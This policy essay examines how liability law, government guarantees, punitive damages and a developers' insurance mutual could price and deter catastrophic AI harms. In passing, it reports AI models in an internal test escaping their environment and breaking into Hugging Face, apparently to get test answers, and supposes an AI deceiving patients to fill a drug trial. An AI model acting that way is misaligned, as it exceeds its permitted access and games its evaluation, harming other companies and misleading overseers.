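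The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula. Each project would receive the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project gets $16 million, of which the government adds $12 million. If a single developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. The formula favours research that several competitors consider useful, though companies could cheat by secretly paying one another to contribute.

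The American terrorism programme includes an annual exercise that could help with pricing. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes how the Treasury sends insurers a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a cargo plane full of fuel into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers have to take part, and at least 90% of those asked respond. The whole programme costs between $4 million and $7 million a year to run.

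Carpenter and colleagues want the government to run the same exercise for AI disasters. It seems well worth the money, because insurers know what it costs to close a port or a hospital network, whatever the cause. But they estimate only how much a scenario would cost, and a fee also depends on how likely the scenario is. Carpenter and colleagues claim that underwriting discipline would play down the least plausible disasters. This is doubtful, because insurers can carefully estimate the cost of a disaster that will never happen.

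### Enforcing the conditions

A government that offers a guarantee can demand audits, incident reports and specific safeguards in return, but these conditions are hard to enforce. If a developer breaks them, refusing to pay after a disaster would punish the victims, and cancelling the guarantee beforehand would achieve little if everybody still expected a rescue.

Industries also come to depend on a guarantee, which makes the threat to withdraw it less believable. The American terrorism programme lapsed for about two weeks around the start of 2015. BOMA International (2026), a trade body for commercial property owners, says that borrowers technically defaulted on loans and that financing slowed. BOMA was lobbying for renewal, so it had reason to emphasise the disruption. Trout wants an AI guarantee to have an expiry date so that companies gradually take back the risk. The terrorism programme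 has had an expiry date since 2002, but Congress has renewed it four times.

The stronger sanction is to stop a developer from training or releasing a model until it meets the conditions. That requires a regulator's powers and inspectors who understand the technology. A state with those powers could impose the same safeguards without offering a guarantee. The guarantee would still matter for compensation, and might make the industry more willing to accept the rules.

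### Losses in the trillions

Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew, as they did in 2001. A backstop would not compensate people for the slowdown, but it might soften it by persuading insurers to keep selling cover. That possibility is the best argument for agreeing the backstop's terms in advance, because much of the harm from a withdrawal would come in the first few months, and Congress took more than a year to act after September 2001.

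A guarantee is much less useful if the direct damage runs into the trillions. The American terrorism programme stops at $100 billion. Carpenter and colleagues mention a modelled attack on nuclear plants that would cost more than $240 billion, which would leave at least $140 billion unpaid. Pool Re's guarantee has no legal limit, but a £1 trillion claim would be about a third of Britain's annual output, and the same disaster would reduce the tax revenue needed to pay it. A government that issues its own currency could always pay the nominal sum, but it could not buy back a destroyed power grid or destroyed hospitals.

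A government could still charge for the risk beforehand, even if it could never pay the claim. If an industry has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $5 trillion of damage, the annual charge could be $500 million, which is the expected loss. Trout acknowledges that his fee can also be seen as a Pigouvian tax, which is a tax equal to the harm an activity is expected to do to other people. For losses of this size, the fee would be only a tax. Developers would have the same reason to reduce the risk whether or not the government promised to cover it.

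## Liability rules for harms too large to pay

A government can charge a developer for the risk it creates whether or not anybody sues, but a liability insurer cannot, because its policy pays only what the developer legally owes to other people, usually plus legal costs. How much of the danger an insurer has reason to reduce therefore depends on liability law. Suppose a model has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, and courts would hold the developer liable half the time. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but an insurer that covers the whole amount expects to pay only $50 million, so a precaution would lower the premium by only half the expected harm it prevents.

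### Who would be liable today

The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) lists four kinds of American liability that matter to insurers. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable injuries. Products liability makes commercial sellers pay for injuries from defective goods. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. Vicarious liability makes employers responsible for their employees' wrongs.

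*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) says that only negligence clearly applies to AI developers at present. No state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. This may matter less than it seems, because products liability is no longer very strict. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that a plaintiff who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is close to proving negligence. Products liability also requires that somebody sold or distributed the product, so it would probably not cover a stolen model, or an internal test like the one from which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

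Suppose criminals use a model to cut off a region's electricity for a month. The family of a patient who died in hospital would have to prove that the developer was careless and that its carelessness caused the death. If the criminals had downloaded the model and run it on their own computers, the developer would have no logs, and the family might not even be able to prove which model the criminals used. A shop that lost a month's sales would probably recover nothing, because negligence law covers purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Much of the cost of a long blackout would be purely financial, and neither the developer nor its liability insurer would owe it.

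Scholars disagree about whether a developer that followed standard practice could be liable for negligence. Gabriel Weil thinks it usually would not be. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he points out that after a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. He expects courts to treat the decision to release a model the same way, so he wants them to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities.

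Ramakrishnan replies that Pennsylvania's highest court has already said a drug company can be negligent merely for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. In the lawsuits he found, the AI developers all said they had taken reasonable precautions, and none argued that the model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. Their choice of defence is weak evidence of how a court would rule, since lawyers avoid arguments that might anger a jury. But the drug case does show that negligence law can cover the decision to release a product.

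He would also let a jury infer carelessness, without further proof, from an obvious malfunction, such as a model encouraging a child to commit suicide. This would help victims when a model acted on its own, but much less when it did exactly what a criminal asked.

### When strict liability deters less

Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, but the rule may not make a developer that faces bankruptcy more careful. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion of damage. The developer can choose among three safety programmes, and the table shows the total cost of each under strict liability.

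| Safety programme | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss | Total cost to developer | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer chooses the basic programme, the worst of the three for society. Under a negligence rule, it could avoid liability by taking reasonable care. If courts accepted the advanced programme as reasonable, the developer would owe nothing after a disaster and would pay only $50 million for the programme, compared with $60 million for the basic one.

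Ramakrishnan's figures don't support his conclusion that negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme too. If courts demanded that programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would stay with the basic one and accept the risk of bankruptcy. Compliance would save it money only if it had more than $30 billion in assets. Under strict liability the threshold is $37.5 billion, so negligence has a fairly small advantage.

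Negligence also compensates victims less well than strict liability, because victims of a careful developer get nothing. But strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause while they earn only part of the benefit. For example, a model that finds software flaws protects many people who never pay for it. Weil argues that if AI's benefits exceed its risks, customers will pay higher prices to cover the liability. This argument holds only for benefits to customers, because developers can't charge the other people who benefit.

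Strict liability may also raise the total cost of insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that it would duplicate cover that people already have and could leave them worse off unless it made AI much safer. This argument is stronger for ordinary injuries than for catastrophes, which could exhaust the funds of the victims' own insurers.

### Weil's punitive damages

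Neither rule can make a developer pay more than it has. Weil's solution is to charge for the largest risks through smaller cases, which the developer can afford. He imagines an AI system that is running a drug trial and cannot recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives some of them into taking part. The drug injures them and they sue. A court would award them compensation, then add punitive damages for the catastrophe that might have followed from deploying the same system. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

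Punitive damages = (probability of the uninsurable harm × its size) ÷ probability of a payable case

Suppose that deploying a system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of $1 trillion in uninsurable harm, and a 10% chance of a case in which the developer can pay damages. The expected uninsurable harm is $100 million, so the court awards $1 billion if that case occurs. Before deployment, the developer expects to pay 10% of $1 billion, or $100 million, the same as the expected harm.

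A fuller formula, in Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, divides the bill among several plaintiffs:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is one plaintiff's punitive award, and N is the expected uninsurable harm. CP is that plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensation the developer should have expected to owe. If the payable case is one injury worth $50 million, CT is 10% of that, or $5 million. CP ÷ CT is then 10, and the award is again $1 billion, provided the last term equals one.

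The last term compares elasticities, which measure how much precautions against one harm also reduce another. EP is 1 if halving the plaintiff's risk also halves the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it reduces that risk by only 10%. EA is the average across all payable harms. A plaintiff therefore gets a smaller share when precautions against their injury do little to reduce the risk of catastrophe.

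Weil also says that CT is simply an estimate of how much payable harm the system has actually done. That would make the award far too small here. CT would be $50 million and the award $100 million, so a developer with a 10% chance of paying it would expect to lose only $10 million. The formula deters properly only if CT is estimated before anyone knows whether a payable case will occur.

Used that way, the formula partly deals with cheap fixes that prevent small harms but not catastrophes. If such a fix halved the chance of a payable case, the award would double to $2 billion, so the developer would still expect to pay $100 million in punitive damages and would save only some ordinary compensation.

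The method fails if payable cases are too rare. The hypothetical system causes 1,000 payable cases for every catastrophe, so awards of $1 billion each add up to the $1 trillion loss. With only ten payable cases per catastrophe, each award would have to be $100 billion, more than many developers could pay. Weil accepts this limit. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he also accepts that developers might concentrate on eliminating small incidents, and says the elasticities must therefore be weighted heavily. A developer that eliminated all the small incidents would never pay punitive damages, even if its system remained very dangerous.

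### Can a jury price a disaster that did not happen?

Weil wants experts to estimate the probability of each way a model could cause a catastrophe. They might estimate a 10% chance that the model is capable of a particular attack and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would carry out the attack if it were, which gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of that attack. Adding up these probabilities gives a minimum for the total risk, because the experts may have missed some ways. The jury would have to assess the risk using only what the developer knew or should have known when it acted.

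Weil concedes that there may be no single correct answer and would let juries choose from the range of reasonable estimates. If experts' estimates ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the award in the example could be anywhere from $100 million to $10 billion.

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* predicts that courts' estimates would be erratic. A company that cares only about average outcomes responds to the average award, so erratic estimates alone matter less than they seem to. But the average could easily be wrong if juries share the same bias, and a bankrupt developer would not pay the highest awards. The paper also suggests that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. This is a serious problem when expert estimates differ by a factor of a hundred, because a lawyer who persuades the jury to accept a low one could save the developer billions.

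Existing law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil acknowledges that no court has based them on harm that might have happened. He expects legislatures to be more willing than courts to change this. But a statute cannot override the Constitution. The punitive award in the example is twenty times the compensation, and in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional.

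American states differ on whether insurers may pay punitive damages. California and New York generally forbid it when the damages punish the policyholder's own misconduct, while some other states allow it. A ban preserves the developer's incentive to avoid harm up to the value of its assets, but it gives insurers no reason to examine the uninsurable risk. If a new law let insurers cover punitive damages, the insurer of the hypothetical system would have to add $100 million to the premium for a catastrophe it could never pay for directly, and it could reduce that charge if the developer made a catastrophe less likely. Insurers would then have a financial reason to consider even the risk of human extinction, which ordinary liability insurance cannot give them.

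Weil's plan would not compensate the victims of a catastrophe. The injured patients would receive $1 billion in punitive damages on top of their $50 million, and the victims of a later catastrophe would have no claim on that money. A legislature could send the punitive damages to a public fund instead, but patients would then have less reason to seek them.

The plan could also make developers more secretive. Ramakrishnan argues that the threat of lawsuits already discourages them from investigating their models' dangers. Under Weil's rule, an internal estimate of catastrophic risk could directly raise the damages. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check that developers are investigating these dangers, whatever the liability rule.

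Economic theory partly supports Weil. Chen and Hua's *Product Safety in the Age of AI* uses a mathematical model to find that making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary cases can benefit society by discouraging them from giving AI too much autonomy. Such a rule can be fully efficient when research reduces AI's risks in general, but not when it specifically targets extreme risks, which is the kind of research Weil most wants to encourage.

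### Trout's Critical AI Occurrences

Trout wrote *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* as an independent researcher, before he joined AIUC. He proposes a special rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

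The developer's liability for these events would be strict, exclusive and limited, as it is for nuclear plant operators. Victims would not have to prove fault, though they would still have to prove which model caused the harm. Only the developer would be liable. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent such an accident at the lowest cost, especially as models act with less supervision. As with reactors, exclusive liability would also reduce accumulation risk.

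The weakness of exclusive liability is that it gives users less reason to be careful. Ramakrishnan describes a university that takes a copy of a model, retrains it badly to diagnose rare diseases, and harms a patient. Under ordinary law, the university may have to pay. But if the same kind of mistake caused a Critical AI Occurrence, the developer would pay for all the harm.

Including near misses would involve insurers earlier. If a model escaped and did $3 million of damage before somebody stopped it, the insurer would pay a $3 million claim and learn how the escape happened. This rule, unlike Weil's, would not add damages for the disaster that the developer narrowly avoided. Somebody would also have to decide what "easily could have" means. The break-in at Hugging Face might qualify because the models escaped their test environment and attacked another company, or it might not because the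 attack seems to have been aimed only at getting test answers. Nuclear regulators had to make a similar choice after Three Mile Island.

Trout would cap developers' liability well above what they can pay and require them to carry insurance. He mentions a cap of roughly $200 billion, and argues that a much higher one would lead developers to do less without making them more careful. A cap above what a developer can pay should not add to moral hazard, because bankruptcy already limits what the developer can lose. If a company has $20 billion and no insurance, victims can collect at most $20 billion, with or without a $200 billion cap.

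Developers have grown since he wrote that in 2024, and for a company that could pay more than $200 billion, the cap would protect its shareholders at the victims' expense. The company would also gain nothing by preventing a $200 billion disaster from becoming a $1 trillion one. Weil objects more broadly that a cap makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people, and he sees its main purpose here as preventing catastrophe.

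The cap is also far above the insurance available. In his later work, Trout considers whether developers could pay about $20 billion in damages, an amount he thinks insurers could mostly or entirely cover. For damages between $20 billion and $200 billion, victims would depend on the developer's own assets or on the state.

### Friedman's shared liability

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a frontier developer could not pay for all the harm it was responsible for, the other frontier developers would pay the rest. Friedman borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations. When an insurer fails, the association charges the surviving insurers and uses the money to pay the failed company's policyholders.

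Suppose five developers have $20 billion each, and one of them has a 1% yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. At present, the other four lose nothing directly if it does. Under Friedman's rule, each of them would pay $20 billion of the $80 billion it couldn't cover. A $300 million precaution that halves the risk would then be worth $100 million a year to each of the five companies. None would pay for it alone, but if each contributed $60 million, each would be $40 million better off.

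Each developer would therefore have a reason to watch the others. It could ask for outside audits, report dangerous practices or give away safety tools. Friedman notes that such tools are hard to sell at a profit because rivals can copy them, but under his rule a company benefits when its rivals use them. This incentive would be much stronger than a nuclear operator's incentive to make another operator's plant safer.

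The table shows who would pay for the $100 billion disaster under each rule. It assumes that Trout's rule comes with $20 billion of compulsory insurance and that the developer is liable in every row except the first.

| Rule | Responsible developer | Other developers | Insurers | Victims, uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence, no carelessness proved | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | $100 billion |
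| Negligence, carelessness proved | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $80 billion |
| Weil | $20 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $80 billion |
| Trout | $20 billion | Nothing | $20 billion | $60 billion |
| Friedman | $20 billion | $80 billion | Nothing | Nothing |

Friedman's rule compensates victims best, but in this example it bankrupts all five developers. No sharing arrangement could pay for a disaster on the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, whose cost to the United States he cites as $16 trillion.

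The responsible developer would normally lose everything before the others paid, so it would be no less careful than it is now. This answers most of the worry in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) that spreading the cost of failures among developers could weaken each one's incentive to be safe. Friedman also considers exceptions for a company whose collapse would be dangerous, perhaps because it was close to a safety breakthrough. If the others began paying after the first $5 billion, the precaution would be worth only $25 million a year to that company. He suggests making it repay the money later. But every large developer would claim that its own collapse would be dangerous, and some of these claims might be true.

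Under Friedman's proposal, a careful company would still have to help pay for a careless rival's accident. He wants riskier companies to pay larger shares, but he suggests measuring risk by computing power, model size and revenue from AI. These reflect a company's size better than its caution, so a careful developer could owe as much as a reckless one of the same size. Using the results of independent safety audits would be fairer, but it could be hard to agree on how to score them.

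The plan also gives competitors a reason to make agreements with each other. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive antitrust law, but suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption is risky because an agreement to delay new models until auditors approve them could make everyone safer and also protect the largest companies from a faster rival. The exemption would have to be narrow, and a regulator would have to make sure companies did not use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers.

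Shared liability is also hard to insure. An insurer covering all five developers would face claims from every one of them after a single accident, so it could not spread the risk among them. Friedman suggests that the developers insure one another, but the money would still come from the same five companies.

The plan depends on first proving that somebody is liable, which Friedman leaves to other laws. Sharing the damages could make that harder to prove. A rival that knew about a dangerous defect would gain by exposing it before an accident, but afterwards it would have a reason to keep quiet, because it would owe money if the victims won.

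### Laws and bills of 2025 and 2026

A July 2026 study of 559 federal court opinions, reported in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, found that American courts have mostly applied existing rules to AI. Legislators have begun to change some of these rules, mainly in response to chatbots that allegedly harmed children.

Ramakrishnan lists several AI liability measures. California's AB 316, now law, stops defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defense, but victims must still prove the rest of their case. The state's SB 243 lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. In Congress, the AI LEAD Act of 2025 would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on products liability. It is the closest of these measures to a general liability rule for developers, but it would not solve the problem of damages too large for them to pay.

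Michigan's SB 760, introduced in 2025, would allow punitive damages for minors harmed by companion chatbots. The bill shares only the use of punitive damages with Weil's plan, which would base them on a catastrophe that has not happened. None of these measures would make developers share one another's liability.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose safety duties on frontier developers but don't create a new rule for compensating victims. Both define catastrophic AI harm, so a legislature that wanted to adopt Trout's proposal could start from their wording, though it would have to decide separately which near misses to include. California's definition includes harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

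## Compulsory cover and a mutual for frontier developers

Liability law determines what a developer owes after an accident, but it doesn't provide for inspections beforehand. Trout argues in his 2025 article that compulsory insurance could lead to such inspections if the law sets strict rules on what policies must cover and who may sell them. Following the two steps of his framework, he asks why developers take too little care and then whether insurers would correct this.

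His employer, AIUC, would gain from a larger market for AI insurance. He states that it did not fund the research, which two non-profit organisations supported. He also thanks Daniel Schwarcz, a leading critic of AI insurance, for comments.

### Why developers may take too little care

The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that firms are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages they would owe. Trout made this argument in 2024 but now thinks, to his surprise, that other problems matter more. He asked whether each developer could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most he thinks any one company can insure. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions and clearly could. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral, then worth about $6 billion, probably could not. Anthropic, at about $60 billion, and OpenAI, at $300 billion, fell in between,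 because their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster or try to get out.

Those figures date from mid-2025. Press reports in 2026 put Anthropic's possible value at $1.5 trillion or more, so a $20 billion claim would be less than 1.5% of it. This supports his change of mind, but only for losses that private insurers could cover. A $2 trillion claim would still bankrupt Anthropic, even with $20 billion of insurance.

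Trout gives more weight to the race for market share. A model that invents fewer facts is a better product, so competition encourages developers to fix frequent, visible failures. Customers would hardly notice research that halved a small risk of a biological attack, and a developer that spent a year on it might lose its lead.

The risk of going bankrupt from poor sales gives start-ups a further reason to hurry. In an economic model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, a firm that mainly fears this takes even less care than its inability to pay full damages would explain, whereas one that mainly fears bankruptcy from an accident takes more care, sometimes too much. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 by one estimate, so it probably feared falling behind its rivals more than bankruptcy from an accident.

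The evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is mostly indirect. Trout cites press reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have more priority. When the survey's examples of such research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, just as many wanted more priority, but fewer wanted "much more". Trout infers from this that catastrophic risks are the neglected part. This is plausible, but the survey measured researchers' opinions, not companies' spending. The break-in at Hugging Face is more direct evidence of poor containment, though it doesn't show that competition was the cause.

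Safety research also costs much more to start than to copy. A developer that discovers a better way to detect deception in models bears the whole cost, while its rivals can use the method once it is published. An insurer that covered all the developers would gain each time one of them adopted the method, so it would have more reason than any single developer to fund the research. However, Trout doesn't expect insurers to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on their customers' existing products.

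Developers also share a reputation. After Three Mile Island, the public turned against the whole nuclear industry. A comparable accident at a careless AI developer could drive customers away from its careful rivals too, leaving them with part of the loss.

Good intentions would not solve this. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging the same dangerous kind of system to be safe. If they judge independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them releases it, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

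It is less clear how much an expected government rescue weakens developers' incentives, since an angry public might demand harsh new rules instead. The companies responsible for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill seem to have received little charity, though Trout says he looked at that case only briefly.

Overconfidence may be a bigger problem. Venture capital rewards founders who gamble, and the developer most eager to build a powerful system first may be the one that most underestimates the danger. That developer is also the least likely to buy insurance, so he thinks the law would have to require it.

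### When insurers work at prevention

Insurers often do little to make their customers safer, partly because inspections are expensive. Supervising a thousand small policies costs far more than supervising one large policy with the same total limit. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A few frontier developers with very large policies would therefore be better candidates for close inspection than thousands of businesses that use chatbots.

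Insurers usually enter a new market by selling a little cover and using the claims to learn what to charge. They can't safely do this with catastrophes, because the first claim might ruin them. Many leave the market, as they did with terrorism. Those that stay have to work out in advance how a disaster could happen, which should also help them prevent it.

Even a diligent insurer can do little about harms that take decades to appear. People who breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued long afterwards, when a higher premium could no longer change what their employers had done. An AI system that harmed its users slowly would pose the same problem.

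Trout finds that mutuals have the best record of any type of insurer. A mutual's policyholders own the company, so they keep whatever it saves by preventing accidents, and they understand one another's business. Even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses. But much of the evidence for mutuals consists of success stories, and scholars may be less inclined to write about a mutual that achieved nothing.

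He also observes that when the Three Mile Island accident happened, the operators already had liability cover from an insurer they did not own, and that their mutual was formed afterwards. One accident isn't enough to show which type of insurer is better.

Competition between insurers can discourage prevention. If an insurer spends $50 million on making a developer safer, a rival that spent nothing can offer the developer a cheaper policy the next year. A monopoly insurer has no rivals to undercut it, so it keeps the benefit of its spending. Trout cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopolies invest more in reducing losses.

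But a monopoly insurer could also hold safety back if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts tend to compare a defendant with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covered the entire industry could limit claims by keeping everyone's standards low. It would want the worst developer to catch up with the others, but it might oppose research that showed they could all do better. Under strict liability, it would have to pay claims whatever the industry's standards were, so it would not have this reason to keep them low. Trout adds that courts sometimes hold insurers liable for safety services they provide badly, which can deter them from offering such services. A law that made only the developer liable would remove that deterrent.

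### A broad mandate and a narrow one

Trout compares two laws that a government might pass.

| | Broad mandate | Narrow mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named kinds of catastrophe |
| Limit | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may leave out catastrophes | Insurers must cover biological attacks, infrastructure failures and similar disasters |
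| Acceptable insurers | Any, including pure captives | Only insurers with a high financial rating, and no pure captives |

Trout expects the broad mandate to achieve very little. Insurers would compete for the new business, perhaps charge too little to win customers and data, and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed. The largest companies would insure through pure captives, which are their own subsidiaries, so nobody outside the company would have a reason to examine the risk. He makes the same objection to letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead of insuring.

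The narrow mandate has the opposite problem, because ordinary insurers might refuse to sell the cover. Insurers told him that they might offer a few hundred million dollars of cover for about 6–10% of the limit each year, whereas cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5%. He expects no insurer to sell much more than $500 million. A law that required $2 billion and did nothing about supply could halt frontier development, which he does not want.

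He proposes that the government encourage developers to form a mutual. If they did not, it would force insurance companies into a joint underwriting association, in which they would share a risk that none of them wants to take alone. The threat should give developers some reason to form the mutual, because a mutual returns any surplus to its members and would charge them much less than the association would.

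Either body would probably be the only insurer in its market. It would have a few large customers and cover only catastrophes. He expects insurers to work hardest at prevention under these conditions, so he thinks the narrow mandate would reduce harm more.

The comparison is somewhat lopsided because one law has nearly all the bad features and the other has nearly all the good ones. Trout accepts that the broad mandate would be better if insurers could not exclude catastrophes. A broad law that also barred pure captives might be better still. He doesn't estimate how much each feature contributes.

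Compulsory insurance has a somewhat encouraging history. Trout and colleagues report that American workplace injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, after the law had required employers to insure against injuries to their workers. Insurers' inspectors helped, but machines and working methods also improved in that period.

A broad mandate would more obviously benefit AIUC than Trout's recommendation would, because the company sells cover for AI agents and would gain many more customers. Trout writes that government intervention in AIUC's own market is hard to justify, because buyers and sellers are already finding each other. AIUC might still earn money by testing models for a mutual.

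A discount on $2 billion of cover would be a fairly weak incentive. The invented firm from the first section has $20 billion in assets and a 1% yearly chance of causing $200 billion of harm, and it can halve that chance for $300 million a year. If the premium equals the expected claim, the cover costs $20 million a year and the precaution saves the firm $10 million of that. If the insurer instead charges 10% of the limit, or $200 million, and halves the price for a safer firm, the saving is $100 million. The precaution is worth another $100 million a year because it protects the firm's own assets, but the total of $200 million is still less than the $300 million cost.

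The insurer would have far more influence through its power to refuse cover, since an uninsured developer could not legally operate. That power would make the insurer something like a licensing authority, so who controls it matters a great deal.

### How a developers' mutual might run

Trout and colleagues describe the mutual as a non-profit "group captive", an insurer that several firms own together. The narrow mandate bars only captives with a single owner, so a group captive could satisfy it. In practice, every frontier developer would have to join, because no other insurer would be likely to sell the cover.

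Raising the capital would be difficult with so few members. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to take part but do not expect them to supply most of the money. In a hypothetical example, five developers each pay in $3 billion to cover one another for up to $15 billion per accident. This layer of cover might sit between ordinary insurance and a state guarantee. Each developer has a 1% chance per year, independent of the others, of an accident that uses up the whole layer.

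The five developers then expect to lose $750 million a year between them, or $150 million each. But the chance of at least one accident in any year is nearly 5%, so to survive a one-in-200 year the mutual has to hold the full $15 billion, 20 times the expected loss. The pool of a thousand independent firms in the first section needed less than twice its expected loss. Pooling still helps, because a developer on its own would have to set aside all $15 billion for the same protection.

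| What the members have to pay for | Cost to each |
|---|---|
| The original fund | $3 billion |
| The yearly cost of that capital, at an invented 8% | $240 million |
| Refilling the fund after one accident | $3 billion |
| Refilling it when the developer responsible is bankrupt | $3.75 billion from each of the other four |
| Refilling it after two accidents in one year | $6 billion |

The developers could avoid holding this capital by promising to pay after an accident, as American reactor owners do for liability and as Friedman proposes for AI developers. Trout doubts that promises are enough. Reactor owners had owed one another such payments since 1975, but they set up their mutual and began seriously inspecting one another only after Three Mile Island, when they also started paying premiums in advance. The shock of the accident may explain the change better than the switch to advance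 payment does.

Premiums would need to vary with each member's risk. If all five members paid the same, a developer that halved its own risk would save the mutual $75 million a year but keep only $15 million of that. If each member's premium matched its risk, the developer would keep all $75 million.

The mutual would therefore need inspectors who could tell a safe developer from a dangerous one. Trout suggests that developers lend it engineers, as nuclear companies do. They would understand the technology far better than most insurers' staff, but the mutual would have to limit what they saw of a rival's work and what they took back to their own companies.

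Members would elect the board. Trout regards this as the closest practical way to let competitors vote on one another's conduct, since a cautious majority could restrain a reckless member. But a majority that wanted to move quickly could also outvote a cautious member. If each member had one vote, any three of the five could control the board. If votes were proportional to premiums, one or two large developers might control it, and a mutual controlled by one developer would be little better than a pure captive.

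He gives no rules for expelling a member. Where cover is compulsory, expulsion could shut a developer down and send its customers to the members who voted it out, so a court would have good reason to look closely at their motives. The board might instead recommend expulsion to a regulator, which would decide. In the meantime, a joint underwriting association could cover the developer at a higher price.

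### Objections to compulsory cover

The most common objection is that nobody can price the risk of a fast-changing technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe. The Substack writer aashishreddy raises it and adds that a biological attack might be hard to trace to a model. In that case, a liability insurer might never have to pay.

Trout accepts that pricing will be hard, but argues that an insurer can make a safeguard a condition of cover without knowing how large a discount it deserves. This assumes that the insurer knows which safeguards work, and cyber insurers often did not. Trout also argues that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage developers from deploying models too widely. This argument is weaker, and not very convincing for a $2 billion policy. A $200 million premium would have been about 1.5% of the $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI projected for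 2025, which is probably too little to slow a company down.

Insurers also coped better with pandemics when they had recognised the danger. Life insurers had modelled pandemics before COVID-19 and came through it fairly well, while many insurers that covered businesses had overlooked their exposure and lost heavily. Trout therefore suggests the mandate could make the insurer search systematically for new threats.

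A second worry is that insurers would lobby against wider liability, because it would increase the claims they have to pay. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, and that a study of American liability reforms in the 1970s and 1980s found surprisingly little influence from insurers. But that study looked at ordinary insurers. A mutual would belong to the developers, who already lobby for themselves, and politicians might mistake its advice for neutral expertise.

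Private inspection might also give a government an excuse not to build its own expertise. Trout takes this concern seriously and says it needs a separate paper. He notes that private and public rules can support each other, as when American car insurers lobbied to make airbags compulsory. But few people know how to assess frontier models, and a well-funded mutual could hire many of those a regulator would need. The law could reduce this problem by giving the regulator access to the mutual's inspection reports.

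Members might protect one another instead of exposing dangerous conduct. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging evidence about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did. Trout uses the story to show that nuclear operators understood that they shared a reputation, but it also shows that companies can protect a shared reputation by keeping evidence from the public. His requirement of a high financial rating would make it harder for members to undercharge themselves, and reinsurers with money at stake would ask questions. Neither would necessarily stop members from keeping a near miss quiet, so they would probably also need a legal duty to report it.

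The largest developers could use a mutual to keep out new competitors. A $3 billion contribution, for example, would have been half of Mistral's value in mid-2025. Trout argues that barring pure captives protects smaller developers, because the largest would otherwise insure themselves and leave the others with nobody to share the risk. He also suggests that required cover could grow with a developer's activity, which would make it more affordable for smaller developers. But members could still set technical conditions that suited their own systems, so a newcomer would need a right of appeal to someone who did not compete with it.

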